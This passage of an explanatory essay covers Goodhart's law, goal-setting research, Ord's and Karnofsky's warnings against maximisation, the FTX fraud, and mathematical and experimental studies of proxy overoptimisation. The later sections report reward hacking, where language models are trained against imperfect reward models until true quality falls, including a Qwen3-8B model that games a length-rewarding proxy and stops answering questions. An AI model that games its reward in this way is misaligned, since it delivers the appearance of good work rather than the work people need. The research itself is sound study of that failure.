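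Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, leading advocates of goal-setting, replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* According to CBS News, they accused Ordóñez and colleagues of relying too much on anecdotes and of generally poor scholarship. The complaint about anecdotes is fair for Sears, because many companies set sales quotas and a scandal at one doesn't show how often quotas do more harm than good. But it doesn't refute the experiments. In a rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez and colleagues repeated that goal-setting is like a potent medicine, with both benefits and systematic harms. Latham and Locke (2009), in *Science and Ethics*, then discussed what should count as evidence against goal-setting.

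The two sides are partly talking about different situations. Locke and Latham, summarising four decades of research, report that performance rises steadily with the difficulty of a goal, as long as the person is committed to it, can reach it and has no conflicting goals. A mechanic who is supposed to bill $147 an hour and also treat customers honestly has conflicting goals. The findings can therefore hold for tasks with a single aim, while Ordóñez and colleagues are right to worry about jobs with several.

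A later experiment by Etkin complicates the claim that targets spoil enjoyment. She gave half of 300 readers a goal of reading as many pages as possible. A page count reduced enjoyment among those without the goal but slightly increased it among those with the goal, although the increase was only marginally significant (p = 0.079). People already trying to reach a number may like to see how they are doing. The comparison doesn't show whether the goal itself made reading more or less enjoyable.

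### What scores are good for

Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong when people maximise simplified scores, but he doesn't think distortion is enough to explain it. Every proxy of this kind leaves out part of a value by definition, but it may still lead to better decisions than a value too complicated to measure. A critic therefore also has to show that outcomes get worse, which Neth's own conditions for harm address. Nguyen's argument from fit does concern outcomes, since badly fitting values are supposed to make life worse, but he supports it mostly with examples.

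Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong. He compares it to outsourcing, in which people save time and effort but lose some control over the details. Many people buy a Fitbit because they expect it to make them walk more, and if it helps them overcome a weakness of will, it may increase their control over their lives. People also seem to be selective about what they track. *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification* (Pan, Reiff and Etkin, 2024), which combined surveys, experiments and website data covering 8,101 observations or participants, found that people prefer to track behaviour they consider important, controllable and not too private. Still, participants in Etkin's earlier research chose to have their steps counted while expecting the opposite of what her experiments found, so people who choose to be tracked don't always know how it will affect them.

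Scores also help people compare options and work together. A minority of the law-school administrators thought the rankings had improved their schools and given applicants useful information. Nguyen describes, in slightly fictionalised form, how humanities departments at his university worked together to resist budget cuts. They agreed to press for 5% more faculty posts and, over a longer period, a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work, but the departments needed targets that a changing group of representatives could track for years, and they had no usable measure of creativity.

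Nguyen calls it *value swamping* when such targets come to dominate the members' own reasoning. A large group has to choose targets that all its members can understand and count, even though no outside institution imposes them. Nguyen thinks this trade-off is worthwhile for some purposes, such as cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. He sees much less reason for everyone to share one precise standard of fitness, music or family life. He recommends *value federalism*, by analogy with a country that makes some laws nationally and leaves others to states or cities. People would accept standard targets for the projects that need them and keep those targets out of the rest of their lives.

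That is easier for a climber than for a law school, which loses applicants if it ignores its rank. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, which published *Engines of Anxiety*, Espeland and Sauder's suggestions for schools include using several measures, especially qualitative ones, being open about their limits, and perhaps refusing as a group to send data to the magazine, as dental schools have done. Nguyen is less confident about what individuals can do. Martin's (2026) review of *The Score* in *Book Review* quotes his answer to whether readers can stop playing somebody else's game: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

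## The argument for doing most of the good rather than the most

Nguyen's value federalism keeps standard targets out of the parts of life that don't need them. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that even the goal of doing as much good as possible shouldn't take over the whole of life, although he helped to found *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. He made this argument in the opening talk at the movement's main conference in February 2023, and again that June in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to do good.

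Ord recommends striving for excellence rather than perfection. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, proposed replacing "do the most good" with "do most of the good that you can". Ord liked the idea but thought the marketing needed more work.

### The last few per cent

Ord imagines someone turning up her effort on a single goal from 0% to 100%. The first increases achieve the most because the best opportunities are still available. Other parts of her life may also improve at first, but then they decline, fastest as she nears 100%. His example is a person who takes up running. She gets fitter, enjoys having a new purpose and watches her times fall. But if she is willing to give up anything for a faster time, she may end up sacrificing her relationships and her career.

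The same could happen to a swimmer who has six ways of getting faster. Together they would save five seconds, and each second is worth 4 points to her. The figures are invented, and each row adds a change to those above it.

| Change | Seconds saved so far | Share of possible gain | Effect on the rest of her life so far | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better coaching | 2.0 | 40% | +2 | 10.0 |
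| Regular training and a better diet | 3.5 | 70% | +3 | 17.0 |
| Extra sessions | 4.3 | 86% | +2 | 19.2 |
| Giving up her hobbies | 4.7 | 94% | −1 | 17.8 |
| Neglecting her friends and career | 4.9 | 98% | −9 | 10.6 |
| Training through injuries and taking steroids | 5.0 | 100% | −24 | −4.0 |

Her life goes best at 86% of the possible improvement in her time. After that it gets worse, and she loses more by cutting the last 0.3 seconds than she had gained up to then. But she gets faster at every step, so if she looks only at the clock, she will never see a reason to stop.

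The argument depends heavily on the order of the rows. Ord says that people sort their opportunities from best to worst, so the last ones bring a tiny benefit and wreck everything else. Wiblin adds that these are the things people were most reluctant to do. Both explanations assume that the swimmer cared about the rest of her life when she chose what to do first. A swimmer who cared only about speed would have no reason to leave steroids until last. If they saved two seconds instead of a fraction of one, she might start with them, and stopping at 80% wouldn't protect her. Moderation therefore works best for those who already care somewhat about what the target leaves out, which includes most people but not search algorithms.

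There is also a more general reason to stop slightly short. Suppose that training for x hours a week, up to 30, gives the swimmer this percentage of the improvement she is capable of:

100 − (30 − x)² / 9.

The first three hours bring 19% of the improvement, but the last three bring only 1%. Any smooth curve is almost flat near its top, so she loses very little by stopping three hours early. If she values anything else that those hours would help, 30 hours is too many.

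But 30 hours would be a disaster only if the other losses were steep, as they are in the table. The reasoning also fails if the goal is still rising steeply when the person reaches her limit, as it might be for a donor whose last pound does as much good as her first.

### From athletes to ethics

Ord is mainly concerned with *utilitarianism*, the moral theory that only the total amount of happiness matters. He admires the theory but doesn't accept it, and he thinks nobody knows which moral theory is correct. Most ways of increasing happiness may also be good for freedom or achievement, but the last few may not be. If freedom matters in itself, someone who maximises happiness could lose a great deal of freedom for very little extra happiness.

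Ord therefore recommends giving some weight to several moral theories. For example, killing a million people to save a million and one would be a gain of one life on a simple utilitarian calculation, but it would be terrible under every other theory. Even someone who was 99% sure of utilitarianism would be taking a 1% chance of doing an enormous wrong to save one extra life. Armstrong's agent similarly looked after variables that had only a one-in-ten chance of mattering. Ord says philosophers still disagree about how to combine the theories.

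Even a person who is certain that only happiness counts has to live with people who disagree. Ord has written about *moral trade*, in which people with different values make deals that each thinks will improve the world. Suppose two friends are each about to give $1,000 to charities on opposite sides of the argument over gun rights. Their gifts would roughly cancel out. If they instead give the $2,000 to a third charity that they both support, each can regard the result as better. Someone who won't compromise on her own goal at all will miss deals like this. Ord admits they are hard to arrange, partly because each friend needs to know that the other wasn't going to support the third charity anyway.

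Ord sees the same pattern in economics and machine learning. A government target for hospital waiting times may work well at first, but eventually staff rush patients through and the quality of care suffers. He thinks that an AI system with an incomplete or badly balanced objective could also improve things for a while and then go catastrophically wrong. Statisticians have a similar problem called *overfitting*, in which a model matches its sample so closely that it makes worse predictions about new data. Overfitting differs from the hospital's problem because it comes from noise in a limited sample, so more data can reduce it.

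### Karnofsky's warning

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism, made a similar argument about the movement as a whole in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). He wrote that maximising anything means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea for anyone who isn't sure it's the right thing to maximise. Effective altruists try to maximise the good, but they can't define or measure it reliably and disagree with each other about what it is. Some think that the more people there are in the long-run future, the better, while others think nearly the opposite, and the two groups would be enemies if they pursued their goals without restraint.

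Karnofsky thought that effective altruists had mostly avoided such trouble. They tended to take an unusual job or give away an unusual amount of money, and otherwise behave much like everyone else. He credited this to their good judgement, because he didn't think the movement's core ideas gave enough guidance on when to stop. After FTX collapsed about two months later, he wrote that he would keep most of the essay but make this part less reassuring.

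One reader replied that people feel more pressure towards moderation than towards extremes, because they want to be liked, want ordinary family lives, and worry about embarrassing the movement. If so, warnings against maximising may mostly reach people who were already holding back. The reply and the warnings could both be right, since a few extreme people with a lot of money can do more damage than thousands of moderate people can prevent.

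### The FTX case

Sam Bankman-Fried, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was making money to give it away and described this as part of effective altruism. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A year later a jury convicted him of two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, as the Associated Press reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026).

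Bankman-Fried testified that he made mistakes but never stole. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the judge had wrongly kept out evidence for his belief that FTX could cover withdrawals. The appeals court unanimously upheld the conviction in June 2026. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, the court held that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, his trading firm, however strongly he believed he might return it. The newsletter writer Molly White notes that some of FTX's investments later did very well and helped repay customers, but this didn't sway the court. Ord likewise thinks that raiding the deposits would have been morally wrong even if one more trade had saved the company.

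None of this establishes why Bankman-Fried committed the fraud. In his February talk, Ord said it increasingly seemed that Bankman-Fried was a *naive utilitarian*, meaning someone who tries to make every decision by calculating which option will produce the most happiness. By June he was more cautious, telling 80,000 Hours that he didn't know the motives and that pride, shame or simple error might explain the case better. He warned against assuming that Bankman-Fried's unusual beliefs must have caused his unusual fraud. Wiblin pointed out that similar scandals have happened at other financial companies, where the moral philosophy of those involved seemed to matter little. The sentencing judge said that Bankman-Fried "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught", which could describe either a utilitarian's calculation or an ordinary fraudster's.

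Ord's argument relies on diminishing returns and on the chance that other things matter, so it would be just as strong if Bankman-Fried had been motivated entirely by greed. A single fraud with an uncertain motive also couldn't show how often maximising leads people to do harm.

### Would a correct maximiser go wrong?

Defenders of maximising can reply that someone who does harm in pursuit of the greater good has maximised badly. Ord partly agrees about FTX. Effective altruists already had a lot of money, so each extra dollar would have achieved less than the one before, and he thinks risking the movement's future to get more made no sense even for a utilitarian. Suppose the good a fund does rises with the square root of its size, and a $4 billion fund can bet everything on a coin toss that will leave it with either $9 billion or nothing. The bet raises the fund's expected size to $4.5 billion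 but cuts the expected good from 2 units to 1.5. A correct maximiser would refuse the bet, and she would also consider how much a lie would damage people's trust in her.

Karnofsky has three answers. First, he doubts that anyone can make the utilitarian case for honesty convincing enough for nearly everyone to accept it. If 80% of the utilitarians in the movement accepted it and 20% didn't, he thinks the movement would be noticeably dishonest, and the honest majority might then have less reason to stay honest. Second, he thinks honesty is good in itself as well as useful. Third, he says spreading a goal can be bad for that goal. A person can believe that telling everyone to maximise the good would create distrust, and that distrust would reduce the amount of good in the world.

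The last answer is hard to dispute, but it concerns only what a movement should tell people. To show that one careful person would go wrong by maximising in private, we need a further argument, something like the optimizer's curse.

Suppose breaking a promise does 10 units of harm on average, including the damage to trust, with a standard deviation of 5. If the harm is normally distributed, breaking a promise would do good in about one case in 44. Now suppose someone judges each case for herself, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10, and breaks a promise whenever she estimates that this would do good. She will break about 19% of her promises. On average, she will expect each broken promise to do about 6 units of good, but it will do about 7 units of harm. Breaking a promise looks best mostly in cases where she has underestimated the harm.

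If she used the Bayesian correction, she would break a promise only when she estimated a gain of more than 40, which would almost never happen. So a correct maximiser would in practice keep her promises, as Ord recommends. But the correction again depends on knowing the size of her own errors, and people who think they are unusually good judges, or that their case is special, will get that wrong.

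### Judging acts without calculating

Utilitarianism is one form of *consequentialism*, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Consequentialists distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which determines whether an act was right, from a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing what to do. Someone can accept that the best act is the one with the best outcome without trying to calculate the outcome of every choice. Ord gives the example of a person who wants to be happy and asks at breakfast which cereal would make her happiest, and then whether she would enjoy it more if she chewed more slowly. She will probably be less happy than someone who eats breakfast without asking these questions.

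Bias is a more serious problem. A person who takes things whenever she thinks they would create more happiness in her hands may find reasons to steal from her friends. If she would do more good by following ordinary rules about theft, then under consequentialism she should follow them. In his doctoral thesis, Ord defended *global consequentialism*, the view that rules, motives and character traits should be judged by their outcomes, just as acts are.

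Consequentialists can keep their theory this way, but they have to concede that trying to maximise the good at every decision is a bad way to live. People also still have to choose a decision procedure. Somebody who invents her own rules by estimating their consequences can make the same mistakes, though less often. Ord therefore suggests starting from common-sense morality, which people have tested for thousands of years.

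But common sense can be badly wrong, as Ord also says. Jeremy Bentham, one of the first utilitarians, argued for decriminalising homosexuality in the 18th century because he considered it a victimless crime. People who never questioned accepted rules wouldn't have reached that conclusion. Still, Bentham argued for changing the law, whereas someone who quietly exempts herself from a rule gives others no chance to find any mistakes in her reasoning.

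### When the best option is ten times better

Stopping short loses little if the last step adds 1%, but in charity the last step can be much bigger. Ord became interested in effective giving partly through a dataset of 108 ways of improving health in poor countries. The typical one cost about $300 for each year of healthy life. Some were about ten times as effective, and a few were about a hundred times as effective. With $3,000, a donor could provide about 10, 100 or 1,000 years of healthy life, depending on which one she funded. If she stopped at 100, she would do far better than most people but would miss 90% of the good she could have done.

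Read literally, Wiblin's slogan is inconsistent with this, because 100 years is not most of 1,000. But a donor can't tell whether she has reached half of the maximum without knowing roughly what the maximum is, and finding that out takes nearly as much searching as looking for the best charity. The highest estimates are also likely to be the most inflated by luck. Ord accepts that errors explain some of the spread, but notes that eradicating smallpox was more cost-effective than anything in the dataset.

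Ord's own pledge suggests a way to reconcile the two ideas. Giving What We Can, which he founded, asks its members to give away at least 10% of their income. Ord reasoned that someone who gives 10% instead of the usual 1%, and chooses charities that are ten times as effective, will do about 100 times as much good. The pledge limits how much of her life she devotes to the goal, and within that limit she can look for the best charity. Moving a donation from one charity to another doesn't threaten her friendships or her career, so the swimmer's problem doesn't arise.

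The problem arises when the largest gains demand everything a person has. A founder who wants to make a billion dollars rather than a million may have to take great risks and neglect everything else. Ord's answer is to pay more attention to character. He suggests treating it as a number, usually between −1 and +1, that multiplies the effect of whatever else a person does. A founder at −0.2 would do a thousand times as much harm with a billion-dollar company as with a million-dollar one. The numbers are only illustrative, but the point about scale is sound, and it gives the movement a reason to check the character of its most ambitious members before helping them.

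### Is good enough good enough?

*Satisficing* means choosing an option because it is good enough. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), the philosopher Ben Bradley objects that satisficing moral theories allow people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. Suppose that saving 99 lives counts as good enough and that 100 people are about to be saved. Such a theory would let someone go out of her way to stop the hundredth rescue, even if she gained nothing by it.

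Ord avoids this objection because he doesn't draw a line between good enough and not good enough. He imagines a choice between saving one life, 99 lives and 100 lives. A strict maximiser says that only saving 100 is right. Ord prefers *scalar consequentialism*, which ranks acts as better or worse without a cut-off. On that view, saving 99 is far better than saving one, and saving 100 is slightly better still, so nobody could justify stopping the hundredth rescue.

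But scalar consequentialism doesn't give anyone a reason to stop at 99 either. Ord accepts that saving 100 lives is best if nothing else is at stake. His case for stopping short depends on the other effects that real options have, such as a broken promise or a large risk, so it is weakest when someone can be confident that she has considered everything that matters.

### Neth's dilemma

Decision theorists usually advise people to maximise a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Neth argues that anyone who tries to do this in real life faces a dilemma. A broad function would cover everything that matters to them, but it is too complicated to write down and use. A narrow function, such as money or years of healthy life, is easy to use but leaves things out. His earlier argument about scarcity implies that maximising a narrow function will eventually make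 things worse if the omitted things matter enough.

One way to avoid the problem would be to do without an explicit utility function. Decision theorists have proved that if someone's preferences obey certain rules, she acts as though she were maximising some utility function. One such rule is that if she prefers opera to dinner and dinner to walking, she must also prefer opera to walking. She could follow the rules without ever writing the function down. Neth replies that the rules require only consistency. A person who cares only about her step count can be consistent, and so could an AI system that would kill everyone.

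Neth concludes that consequentialist decision procedures, including cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, are often self-defeating in the long run. He criticises the method of choosing, so consequentialism could still be right about which outcomes are best.

The conclusion seems too strong for many of the people it covers. In the model, the optimiser moves all available resources towards the measured features. A donor who spends a tenth of her income on whatever provides the most years of healthy life can't do that, because the rest of her income and everyone else's resources still support the other things she values. A health ministry that spent its whole budget by the same measure would be closer to the model, as would a movement that persuaded its members to devote their whole lives to maximising one number.

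Neth also allows that a narrow function may be safe to use if people don't optimise too hard. They don't need to write down everything they value, but they do need to notice when things are getting worse overall. That can be difficult because the harm may appear late or have another cause, so they may go well past the best stopping point before they find out where it was.

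## Whether pressing harder reverses the gain or only stops adding to it

Whether optimising past the best stopping point leads to levelling off or to reversal depends on what the overrated options are worth.

Suppose one option in a hundred is flawed. A flawed option is worth −5, but the proxy always ranks it first. The proxy scores all other options correctly, and their values follow a standard normal distribution. The searcher draws some options at random and takes the one with the highest score.

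| Options compared | Chance that at least one is flawed | Average worth of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.05 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.86 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.93 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 |
| 35 | 30% | 0.00 |
| 100 | 63% | −2.25 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | −5.00 |

The first few draws help because they raise the quality of the best sound option and seldom include a flawed one. After eight draws, the best sound option improves more and more slowly, while each extra draw still has a 1% chance of being flawed.

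If flawed options were worth 0, like a typical sound one, the average would peak at about 1.5 and then sink back to 0. A very hard search would achieve nothing, but it wouldn't do harm. If flawed options were worth 4, the average would rise to 4 and level off. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell these three cases apart.

### How common the large errors are

Real proxies make errors of many sizes. To study them mathematically, researchers usually write the proxy as the goal plus an error, keep only the options whose proxy score is above some threshold, and raise the threshold.

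*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. To reach a score of 10, a perfect option needs an error of 9 and a worthless one an error of 10. The result depends on how much more common an error of 9 is than an error of 10. The table shows how many perfect options reach that score for each worthless one, if the two are equally common to begin with. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the chance of a power-law error larger than x is 1/x³.

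| Score needed | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With normal errors, a higher threshold favours good options more and more, so pressing harder keeps helping. With exponential errors, good options' advantage stays the same as the threshold rises, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the goal levels off. With power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, the advantage disappears, so the options that pass become almost a random sample and their average worth goes back to one half. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for a power law show the goal rising and then falling sharply.

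*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions. Its results on thresholds assume that the error is independent of the goal, so an option's true worth gives no information about how badly the proxy misjudges it. If large errors thin out faster than any exponential, as normal errors do, and the goal has no upper limit, then raising the threshold raises the average value of the goal without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that they thin out more slowly than any exponential, and the goal's own tail is sufficiently lighter, then raising the threshold eventually returns the goal to the average it had before any selection. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in these theorems the optimiser ends up with no gain rather than a loss.

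The difference depends on the most likely way for an option to reach a very high score. Suppose the options' true values follow a standard normal distribution and one option scores 10. If the errors follow the same distribution, that option is about 70 billion times as likely to have a true value of 5 and an error of 5 as to have an average true value of 0 and an error of 10. If the density of the errors instead falls with the fourth power of their size, the second combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the first.

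Heavy-tailed errors do little damage if the goal's tail is even heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that in this case, when both the errors and the goal follow power laws, the proxy becomes an almost perfect guide to the goal among the top options. Investment may sometimes be like this, since financial returns are heavy-tailed and the most extreme results could reflect real profits.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule for how selective to be. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, they advise keeping at least the top 14% of options. This seems too strict as a general rule. In another of their examples, with a power-law goal, the rule would have limited a search to keeping at least one option in 256, but results on the goal didn't start to get worse until the search kept only about one in four million.

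### When the worst options are the most overrated

Independent errors can eliminate the gain, but in these results they don't push the goal below its starting average. It falls below that average only if bad options are more likely than good ones to receive very large positive errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but have heavier tails for worse options. As the proxy score required for selection rises, the selected options get worse without limit. Checking the proxy for bias and typical error at each level of the goal would not reveal the problem.

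El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to someone whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows. The proxy underestimates how quickly they drift. Across the candidate algorithms, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider good. But of 100,000 algorithms, the one with the highest proxy score achieves only 986 on the goal, while the best achieves 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the algorithm with the highest proxy score can do badly on the goal even when the two correlate well overall.

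Dependence doesn't always do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a goal and an error that are jointly normal and may be correlated. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then each extra point of proxy score changes the goal on average by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If the goal and the error are jointly normal, each extra point of score changes the expected goal by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. This is always positive if the goal varies more than the error, which Majka and El-Mhamdi assume. For example, if a = 4 and b = 1, it is 0.8 when c = 0 and 1 when c = −1. Without their assumption it can be negative, as when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, which gives −0.25. But the relationship is a straight line, so the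 expected goal can't rise and then fall. If the slope is negative, favouring higher scores lowers the goal on average from the start, and checking a few ordinary options should reveal this.

In this model, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options still shrinks to zero, even while the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. A falling correlation is therefore weak evidence that we should stop optimising the proxy.

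Their second model pairs an exponential goal with heavy-tailed errors that are largest for nearly worthless options. As selection gets stronger, the average goal falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. The goal averages 1 before selection. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, it averages about 0.01 with a fairly heavy tail but only 0.0001 with a lighter one. So tail thickness isn't a reliable measure of danger when errors depend on the goal.

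Even light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of the goal don't guarantee unlimited gains. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normally distributed, and only options worth between −1 and 1 have any error. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from these middling options. As the score rises, the average worth of the options that reach it seems to tend to 1, rather than the 0 given in the paper, because the best of the middling options need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. The gain is capped in either case.

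### The strong version and the evidence from overfitting

In a 2022 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure effectively enough makes the thing it was meant to measure get worse, rather than merely stop improving. He drew the idea from overfitting, where the proxy is a model's error on its training data. As training continues, that error keeps falling, but the error on new data falls at first and then rises.

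But large neural networks often don't follow this pattern. As El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain, they usually perform best when they have far more adjustable parameters than they need and fit their training data perfectly, noise included. In many cases the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the fit to the training data improves, which is called *double descent*. Someone who stopped at the first rise would miss the better results that come later.

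So the strong version isn't a universal law, even in the field that inspired it. But the exception may not apply in other fields. Many different networks can fit a sample perfectly, and current training methods tend to find ones that also work on new data. There is no obvious reason why the easiest way to raise a school's test scores would also improve learning.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar curve in their own model with log-normal errors. The goal rose, fell and then rose past its first peak, but they warn that the numerical results may be unreliable. Even if the results are right, the second rise can't last, because log-normal errors are heavy-tailed, and by Kwa and colleagues' theorem the goal must eventually return to its starting average.

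### Experiments with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, which has been trained on human judgements to score the language model's answers. Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they called the gold scores. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies, using up to 90,000 of the large model's comparisons between pairs of answers.

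They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In *reinforcement learning*, training adjusts the language model itself to earn higher proxy scores. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

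best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing, which is reversal.

The gain from best-of-n can fall slowly after its peak. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.90 with ten answers, 1.25 with a thousand and 1.16 with 60,000. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence to do the same good or harm, but nothing keeps it close to the original model, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

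Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data for them led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Optimising a larger language model against the proxy raised its gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

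The main weakness is that the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. It also has the same basic design as the models trained to imitate it, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. The curves show what happens when one model is used as a proxy for another, and the decline against real human judgement could be larger or smaller.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they would let the gold score keep rising. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails by scoring 30,000 random strings of text with each of two public reward models. They also used one of the models to score 16,000 passages written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of random strings gave an ambiguous result. They conclude that the errors in Gao's experiment probably depended on quality, with high-error answers tending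 to be bad.

This seems plausible but isn't established. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores rather than of the errors, and they acknowledge that a more powerful search might find extreme scores that theirs missed. They also say that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao used, may have had heavy-tailed errors even if the public ones don't.

Gao's curve has a similar shape when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on human preferences. The reinforcement-learning formula fits the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The study used GPT-4's verdicts as the goal, so again no people judged the results.

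### Why a path can turn at a boundary

Karwowski and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), paired true rewards with imperfect proxies in small simulated environments where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They then increased the optimisation pressure on the proxy step by step. The true reward eventually fell in roughly one in five of their experiments. In the rest, pressing harder did not reverse the gain over the range they tested.

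"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" explains geometrically why the true reward can fall as a policy is optimised for a proxy. We can describe any policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible combinations form a solid shape with flat faces, and improving the policy means moving through this shape. Inside the shape, the policy can move straight in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. This also raises the true reward if the directions of increase for the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and the direction along the face that raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

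A cleaning robot is a simpler example. Its owner values each vacuumed room and each dusted room equally, but the proxy counts only vacuumed rooms. The robot initially plans to dust two rooms and vacuum none. It has 6 units of battery, and dusting a room uses 1. It spends the spare battery on vacuuming first, and gives up dusting only when no spare battery is left.

| Battery needed to vacuum a room | Value at the start | Value when the battery runs out | Value at the highest proxy score |
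|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 unit | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Half a unit | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The proxy leaves out dusting in all three rows, and dusting always ends at zero, as the scarcity theorem implies. The value, however, falls in the first row, levels off in the second and keeps rising in the third. Once the robot is using all its battery, it can vacuum more rooms only by dusting fewer. The battery each task uses determines how many dusted rooms it gives up for each extra vacuumed one, and so whether the total value rises or falls. Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to work out when to stop optimising the proxy early.

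### Newer language models

Gao's experiment used GPT-3 models, and models have changed a great deal since then. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. Gao and colleagues had found that more data helped, but had not found a clean formula for how much.

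Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. The formula explains between 97% and 99% of the variation in their results, and it holds for different sizes of proxy, for noisy preferences and for two methods of optimisation.

The formula comes from a model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. With M comparisons of two answers each, the best answer that can be identified is the best of 2M draws, which improves very slowly as M grows. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, the ceiling is about 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%.

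According to the formula, more optimisation can't add to the gain once K passes log M, because the proxy contains no more information about which answers are good. Performance on the goal could still fall. The theorem sets only an upper limit for every method of optimisation, and optimising a badly fitted proxy could leave a model well below that limit. Gao's falling curve is therefore compatible with Aouad's flat ceiling.

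Sahoo and Shenk (2026) report a much larger failure in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with a proxy that rewarded legal citations, legal jargon and length. The average proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, but the model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

Most of this fall came from missing answers. The model gave an answer in the required form 90% of the time before training and 10.9% of the time afterwards. The proxy kept rewarding length beyond the limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model wrote up to the limit and often never reached the line for its answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether it had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. In the roughly 35 cases where the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training.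 That sample is too small to show that the model's legal reasoning survived, and the proxy is too crude to represent the reward models that developers normally use.

The size of the reversal also depends on how missing answers are scored. When a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer -1 and no answer 0, the average score fell only from 0.10 to 0.03. A client who needed an answer would care more about the first comparison, but one who could ask somebody else might prefer this one.

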